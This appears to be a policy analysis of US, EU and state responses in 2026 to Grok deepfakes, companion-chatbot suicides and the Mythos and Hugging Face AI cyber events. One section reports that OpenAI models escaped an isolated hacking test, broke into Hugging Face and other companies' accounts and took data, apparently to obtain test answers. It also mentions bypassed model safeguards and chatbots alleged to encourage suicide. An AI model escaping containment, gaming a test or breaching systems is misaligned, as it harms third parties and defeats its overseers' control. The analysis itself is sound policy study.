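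Governments that could block a service acted first. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, Ng and Tarigan reported on 12 January in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). India had already given X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). On 14 January xAI said it had restricted image editing and would stop users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where that was illegal, which it did not name. Malaysia restored access that month. British, EU and French authorities opened or widened investigations, and Paris prosecutors raided X's office on 3 February.

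The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use to Americans in January because its duties for platforms did not start until May and its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes many pictures of people in bikinis. The Senate responded in January by passing a new version of the DEFIANCE Act. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that the House had still not taken up the bill and that the television personality Paris Hilton had joined advocates that day to demand a vote.

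The European Union went further by banning some of the tools themselves. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers AI systems sold to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such material from being made. Grok is a general chatbot, so the rule on missing safeguards is more likely to apply to it.

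EU legislators added the ban to an existing bill, the European Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its rules. American advocates had passed the right-to-know law the same way after Bhopal. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its account of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

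### Two deaths and their parents' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play invented or famous people. His mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that they had designed a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships and did not respond adequately when her son spoke of suicide.

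Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the product had contributed to Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant and had encouraged his suicidal thoughts when it should have firmly directed him to other people. In a November court filing, OpenAI denied causing his death and said his misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to it.

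Stone's theory predicts this kind of dispute. The parents blamed a careless and profitable design, while OpenAI placed at least part of the responsibility on the user. Most people found the parents' account easier to accept when the user was a child. The families also had records of the conversations, which are unusually direct evidence of what a product did. But suicide seldom has a single cause, and a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

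The lawsuits made the deaths public. On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who withheld her name testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. The companies made concessions that autumn without waiting for Congress. OpenAI introduced parental controls, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18. In late October, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

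### California signs one chatbot bill and vetoes another

California was ready sooner because state senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months before Adam Raine died. Garcia campaigned for it. In September the Assembly approved it 59–1 and the Senate gave final approval 33–3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243 covers "companion" chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Its operators must:

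- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide or self-harm, including referral to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to prevent it from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

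People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York had already adopted a narrower law through its state budget that May. It requires companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol and to disclose that they are not human.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology trade groups campaigned against it. Newsom said he supported its aim but feared it could amount to a total ban on children's use of such tools. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored AB 1064 and withdrawn its support for SB 243 because it thought amendments had made SB 243 too weak.

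Many other states then took up the issue. By August 2026, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank generally wary of technology regulation. In September the Pennsylvania House passed one, although a senior Republican called it invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026).

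### Sympathy was not enough

In the cases where measures succeeded, the victims were identifiable, and they or their parents could speak about the harm. It was easy to say who had done what to whom. The remedies resembled existing law, both parties supported them, and the opposition was weak or had obtained amendments. Because these features occurred together, listing them cannot show which ones mattered, and the bills that failed are more informative.

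| Measure | People at the centre of the campaign | Main requirement | Main obstacle | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Berry and Mani | Platforms remove images; posters face prison | Digital rights groups | Law, May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Swift, later women targeted with Grok | Victims can sue makers and sharers | No House vote | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026 |
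| California SB 243 | Setzer, later Raine | Disclosure, crisis protocol, right to sue | Industry concerns, eased by amendments | Law, October 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | Setzer and Raine | No companion chatbots for minors unless safe | Technology trade groups, then the governor | Vetoed, October 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Setzer and Raine | Ban on AI companions for minors | Objections to age checks; no floor vote | Passed a Senate committee |
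| KIDS Act | Children harmed online | "Reasonable policies" and parental controls | Senators who want a stricter law | Passed the House |

Grieving parents supported both bills that became law and bills that failed. The two Californian bills come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same governor decided on both on the same day, in response to the same deaths. He signed the bill that regulated how companies ran their product and vetoed the one that might have taken it away from a large group of customers. Sympathy made it hard to argue for doing nothing, but companies could still oppose a particular remedy.

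The DEFIANCE Act is harder to explain. It had famous victims, support from both parties, a close precedent and no strong industry opponent, and the Senate passed it twice. But it lacked a powerful supporter in the House who would insist on a vote, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act had a committee chairman and the First Lady behind it. This is only a plausible explanation for why the DEFIANCE Act stalled in the House, since House leaders rarely say why they leave a bill alone.

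The chatbot bills stalled partly because too many legislators wanted to lead. The KIDS Act, which includes parental controls for chatbots, passed the House 267–117 on 29 June 2026, 11 votes above the two-thirds of those voting that the procedure required. The rival Senate bill would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that senators and child-safety groups thought the House bill too weak without that duty, while free-speech groups thought it already gave officials too much power.

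Blumenthal had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before it passed, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, including one on chatbots, which Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described as setting up a clash with the House. In June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework for chatbots and children (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In July, another bipartisan pair of senators proposed barring chatbots from romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

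In 1970, competition for credit between Nixon and Muskie made one clean air law stricter. On harm to children, such competition has instead divided support among several bills. The sponsors agree that the problem is terrible, but each has a different answer on whether platforms should owe a duty of care, whether they must check users' ages and whether states may impose stricter rules.

### Cloned singers and fake candidates

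Tennessee's ELVIS Act shows that a legislature can act quickly without a harmed child or a scandal. Governor Bill Lee announced the bill in January 2024 and signed it ten weeks later, after both chambers passed it unanimously. A 1984 state law, which followed a dispute over Elvis Presley's estate, already protected a person's name and likeness. The new act added voice and allowed lawsuits against companies that offer tools whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission.

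The musicians and record companies who wanted the law employ many people in Tennessee, while most AI companies are elsewhere. In Wilson's terms, this is closer to client politics than to the entrepreneurial politics of safety law, since a compact group gained and few people in the state expected to lose by it. The beneficiaries had less influence in Washington. In September 2026, Senator Cruz, the main sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, blocked Marsha Blackburn's broader deepfake bill. Deepfake bills therefore do not always have a political advantage. Congress agreed about sexual images but disagreed about wider rights over a person's face and voice.

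Legislators also had a personal interest in regulating election deepfakes, because they could be the next targets. Texas and California passed the first laws in 2019, and about half the states had one by 2025. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was an obvious example to cite for later bills. The laws typically required a label or prohibited deceptive fakes shortly before a vote. These remedies cost the state little and resembled existing rules on campaign advertising.

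Courts struck down some of these laws. In July 2024 Musk shared a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and Newsom said such a thing should be illegal. In September he signed one law against distributing deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody, sued at once. A federal judge blocked most of the first law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech. He also struck down the platform law, because a federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post.

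Election deepfake laws were easy to pass partly because politicians agreed that fakes of politicians were dangerous. But their focus on politics also made them vulnerable to legal challenge, because American courts give political speech, including satire and even many falsehoods, their strongest protection. By contrast, state supreme courts in Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real sexual images without consent. Those rulings also support laws on sexual deepfakes, but not fully, because they relied partly on privacy and a fake does not reveal a private fact.

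### Objections and the enforcement record

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly accept its criminal provisions and object to the 48-hour removal rule. Platforms risk a fine for wrongly leaving an image up but almost nothing for removing a lawful one. The Act has no equivalent of the counter-notice that lets people challenge a copyright removal. Encryption advocates add that services cannot inspect end-to-end encrypted messages. Feiner warns in *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* that the law could help government censors more than victims. Trump gave this fear some basis in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the bill "for myself, too".

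Supporters reply that a valid request must concern an intimate image, so the law doesn't let anyone remove ordinary criticism. They also say that a fake can reach a whole school in an afternoon, which makes a lengthy review useless to the victim. Both points are fair, but neither addresses false reports of lawful images. Congress could have added a penalty for knowingly false requests without slowing honest ones.

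There is so far little evidence of how often either problem occurs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act and, according to Newsroom America, sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* dates the first criminal conviction to April 2026. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), the department seized the sites in June. Seizing a specialised site is easier than proving that a large platform acted too slowly.

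Laws aimed at the tools raise a different free-speech problem. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, thinks such apps deserve contempt but considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The European version exempts systems with effective safeguards, so makers of general image tools have a way to comply.

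The main worry about laws on children and chatbots is privacy, because a company that must treat minors differently has to find out who is a minor. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the KIDS Act to push services towards checking driving licences, passports or faces, even though it does not explicitly require age verification. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that another federal bill would override parents' judgement. Ambrose argues that many chatbot bills copy age checks and blanket bans that worked poorly for social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards.

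These objections apply much more strongly to the GUARD Act than to SB 243. California's crisis protocol protects users of every age, so a company can follow it without asking anyone for identification. The extra duties for minors depend on whether the operator knows a user is a minor, which is a weakness because a company may prefer not to find out.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and Vergnolle argues that regulators should enforce this duty before legislators write another. X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The new ban has the advantage of applying directly to the tool's maker, regardless of how a platform describes its risks. Its fines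 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But one EU country's communications regulator said practical enforcement arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

The investigations that began in January have been slow. The European Commission had not decided its case against X when the ban took effect in December. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had not issued even a provisional finding by 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but must first give the company a chance to respond. Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented, according to The News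 International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

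## What did the Mythos model and the Hugging Face breach change in Washington?

Two events in 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, though neither produced the kind of victims who had helped the deepfake and chatbot bills. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in the world's most widely used software. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Because Mythos was a demonstration of a capability and the breach was a real incident, they allow a rough comparison of how Washington responds to each. By early December, it had responded with an executive order, 18 days of export controls, several bills and a set of voluntary promises, but no statute.

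### Anthropic announces Mythos

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave only trusted partners access to the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon previewed a similar model to its own selected partners.

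The Mythos announcement was a demonstration, like the test tubes at the White House, but outsiders could check it more easily because partners with access could use the model themselves. Federal agencies also rushed to get access.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what the model might do to their industry. According to an AI campaigner cited in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also voiced grave concerns about the latest models.

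Anthropic was a poor messenger for this administration. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, had accused it of fearmongering the previous autumn. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) recounts that the government had also labelled the company a national security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The warning probably had more influence once administration officials repeated it.

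Bessent came closest to being a policy entrepreneur inside government. He did not oversee AI testing, but he pressed for faster action to protect banks and critical infrastructure. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he clashed over this with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom he thought too slow. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rarely dealt with AI policy but took Bessent's concerns seriously and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. One of its sources said that companies trusted Bessent as "a sober actor". He had no model to sell and no record of campaigning on AI, so his influence fits the experiments in which legislators gave more weight to a staff member than to a lobbyist.

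### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In early May the White House seemed ready to regulate AI models strictly. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said models like Mythos should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Commerce Department's testing centre had just announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models.

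Officials planned a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order and invited the heads of leading technology companies. Trump cancelled it at the last minute, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised the president, had intervened shortly before, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Trump was not keen on the order either.

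He signed a revised version on 2 June. It does three main things:

- Security agencies must strengthen the defences of federal networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with companies, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- Agencies design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners.

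A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, but Sacks secured the shorter period. He and an official at the National Economic Council also pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico calling the result the AI industry's "latest victory".

Accounts differ on what the industry defeated. Axios describes the cancelled version as stricter and reports that some people involved wanted compulsory testing. CSIS compared the signed order with the leaked draft and found that sharing was voluntary in both. The industry's supporters therefore seem to have shortened a voluntary review and kept a compulsory one out of the leaked draft.

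Bessent gained from the order too, because it put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse and gave Cairncross's office only a consulting role. CSIS questioned this arrangement, since much of the government's technical expertise is in the offices that were not given the lead role.

### Did the government's policy really change?

Many observers thought Washington's attitude to AI had changed sharply. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called the new attitude "a sea change", and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that it was "a 180". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation described "an immense shift" in tone to NOTUS. In September, Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the June order and a national security memorandum issued four days later.

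CSIS disagreed, concluding that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The order's first line attributes American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to over-regulate. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) also found that AI safety was not the strategy's main focus. The administration had come to focus more narrowly on hacking and national security, which fits Schiff's finding that federal officials notice some kinds of AI problem much more readily than others.

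Axios and Chowdhury disagree with CSIS partly because they were reacting to what officials said in May, before Trump cancelled the first order, while CSIS was judging the text he signed in June. CSIS has the better case on the text, because a company that ignored the invitation to share its models would break no rule.

The administration acted with less restraint. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was available to the public with added safeguards. Amazon had found a way around those safeguards and taken its concerns to Bessent. Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to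 Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help build a common scale for grading "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

That summer, according to OpenAI, officials also asked for its GPT-5.6 Sol model to be held back at first. The company released the model widely on 9 July, after talks about safeguards. The administration denied running a licensing system, but Axios thought the controls on Anthropic had effectively created one.

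This is the best evidence that Mythos changed the substance of policy as well as its tone. Officials who had just ruled out licensing by executive order took a leading American product off the market by other means. They used a power that already existed, as the FCC did in its ruling on cloned voices, so they didn't have to wait for Congress. But the formal controls applied to one company and lasted 18 days, and a later administration could choose not to use them this way again.

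### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an automated attacker had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face and took data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

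Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the attack before OpenAI got in touch. On 28 July OpenAI said the models had also compromised accounts on other companies' services.

The breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Mythos does, because it was sudden, rare and harmful, and the company responsible had not arranged it. It fits less well with his criterion that the harm be concentrated on a particular place or "community of interest". A bank customer can imagine losing money to hackers, but few voters had heard of Hugging Face or could say how the breach had harmed anyone.

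People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the test system had been "highly isolated", which made the escape sound like an accident that happened despite good precautions. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory, which in Stone's terms is a story about carelessness. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, complained that American models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack because the requests looked like hacking. His staff instead used a Chinese model that they could run themselves, and he concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions.

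Kahn and Forlini found experts on both sides of that argument. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the government to support competitive American open models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict such models, and would then owe companies more help defending themselves. As with Three Mile Island, the same accident seemed to support opposite policies. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation. Megan Garcia and the mother of Elliston Berry had gone to legislators for a remedy, but Hugging Face, the main victim of the breach, wanted fewer safeguards on some models.

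Congress first responded ten days after OpenAI's announcement, when the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Altman to request a briefing, a smaller step than a public hearing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they expressed concern that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had seemingly failed to notice in real time. They also raised Hugging Face's complaint about guardrails that obstruct defenders.

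### The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the hack in its headline. The draft of a separate bill by Moran, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is dated 23 June.

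The FRONTIER Act also existed before the shock, as Kingdon's theory predicts. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published their first draft in early June (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They had revised it by the week of OpenAI's announcement. Republican Erin Houchin, a supporter, then used the breach to argue for the bill in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

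The table uses the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and, for the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Companies that offer AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and that earned at least $500 million from them the year before | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger spenders |
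| **Main duties** | Keep the ability to restrict or shut down the system; report incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; larger developers also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit |
| **Emergency power** | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Commerce can restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
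| **Highest civil penalties** | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| **State laws** | Leaves state AI laws in place | Bars states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed outside body to assess whether their safety measures are good enough.

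The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach its sponsors cited. It defines a "covered incident" as something that happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report and that Homeland Security had no power to intervene.

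The government could have replied that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have had to decide. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out the further difficulty that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released one of the two models. Homeland Security could change by rule which companies and systems the law covers, but the bill gives it no similar power to redefine an incident.

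Some exclusion for tests makes sense. Developers provoke bad behaviour to find out what a model can do, and they would test less if every alarming result could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion could be limited to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. The sponsors wrote their draft before news of the breach, which may explain why they did not include this limit. Drafting a bill in advance saves time, but the bill may not cover the kind of accident that later happens.

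The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have covered this case better. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach. The bill's emergency power is harder to use because it requires a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The breach caused no harm on that scale, although officials could have argued that it revealed such a risk. The bill would also make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophe, which might stop them from improvising with other laws.

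In August, Democratic representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing models in the FRONTIER Act and for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The new language would have made the bill address the breach more directly.

Advocates were more willing to support the other bill, the Kill Switch Act. Five groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. ArcaMax reported that two of the five had criticised Obernolte and Trahan's June draft for overriding state laws, and that one had run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on such laws.

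### September in the Senate

When Congress returned after the summer, AI companies had issued new warnings about the national security risks of frontier models. On 14 September Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and called the issue a "hoax". The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said the companies could "self-police".

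Senate Republicans were less dismissive but no closer to a vote. Their leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote soon. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

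Senators proposed very different remedies. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, while Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of the proposals to advance.

Kennedy tried the least demanding approach, a bill requiring a shutdown switch that companies would control themselves. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the session after them. Rand Paul's objection stopped even the shutdown-switch bill, and a Republican objection also blocked Mark Warner's bill.

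### A voluntary accord, then deadlines

The White House instead announced an agreement with the industry. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord with four commitments. The accord gave no dates for meeting them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A government AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

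On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

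The promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But California's legislators removed outside audits from SB 53, so on this point the accord goes further than the best-known state law.

The accord also addresses the problem that the breach exposed more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. The companies agreed to controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face, but the similarity doesn't prove that the breach caused the commitment, because Mythos and the warnings of early September had raised similar fears.

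### After the elections

In November, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He argued on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

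The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. On 19 November Trahan's office published a revised outline under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. By the end of the month nobody had published a bill with that change. Meanwhile, Lieu was drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

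Both bills will expire in early January unless Congress passes them first. By early December, the two events had produced the following results on the ladder of outcomes.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Rung | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Three more companies agree to government testing | Voluntary commitment | Companies can withdraw |
| 2 June | Order on AI and cybersecurity | Executive order | Binds agencies, while companies may decline |
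| 12–30 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Closest to an agency rule | One company, 18 days |
| July | Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts | Bill introduced | No vote in either chamber |
| 31 July | Bipartisan letter to OpenAI | Below a hearing | Only requests a briefing |
| September | Kennedy's and Warner's bills | Bill introduced | Republican objections |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | No dates |
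| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | Voluntary commitment | No penalty for missing them |

The only binding restrictions on a developer followed the Mythos demonstration, while the Hugging Face breach led mainly to bills and letters. This doesn't show that demonstrations work better than real incidents, because Mythos came first, and by July the executive branch had already taken many of the steps available to it without Congress. Mythos also threatened banks, which are well organised and have the Treasury secretary's attention. The effects of the two events may also add up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

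### Why was there no statute?

The absence of a federal law is less surprising given that less than five months had passed since the breach. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 11 months from introduction to signature even with almost no opposition, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Birkland's two-year period for judging an event's effects runs until July 2028. Still, a bill can make progress long before it passes, and neither House bill had reached a committee vote by the end of November. Five explanations are worth testing.

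**Presidential opposition** has the most direct evidence. Trump, who could have vetoed a bill, publicly rejected the need for new rules, and Johnson, who largely controls what the House votes on, took a similar position. Republicans have defied the administration on AI before, most clearly when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. But that vote only had to block a proposal, whereas a safety law would need the leaders' active help to pass. Trump does not oppose every AI law, since he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He seems to object to restrictions on the companies that develop AI.

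**The dispute over state laws** clearly hurt the FRONTIER Act, since safety groups that wanted federal rules opposed the June draft's provisions on state laws. But the Kill Switch Act was also stuck in committee, even though it leaves state AI laws alone and had sponsors from both parties, so the dispute cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter more in 2027, because Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting higher standards.

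**The election calendar** left Congress little time to act. OpenAI revealed its role in late July, shortly before the summer recess, and Barrasso mentioned the crowded schedule in September. But the calendar does not explain why Congress passed nothing between April and July, when Mythos was already well known. After the election, the incentives differed from those of 1980, when supporters of Superfund accepted a weaker bill because they were about to lose power. In 2026 the Democrats were about to gain power, so those who wanted strict rules had a reason to wait. Republicans who wanted to override state laws had more reason to settle quickly, but by the end of November there was little sign that they had.

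**The lack of victims** probably mattered more in Congress than in the White House. Officials there acted on Mythos because of the harm it might do. Members of Congress answer to voters, and no constituent could tell them how the breach had hurt a son or daughter. However, grieving parents supported the GUARD Act, and it still had not reached a vote in the full Senate. Victims might have made it harder for Trump to call the danger a hoax, but they would not have settled what the law should require.

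The **unready bills** explanation, in its simple form, is the weakest of the five, because drafts of both House bills existed before OpenAI announced its part in the breach. But Congress had no agreed bill that fitted the problem. One House bill excluded structured tests, the other's position on state laws began to change only in November, and Thune and Klobuchar had not published theirs by mid-September.

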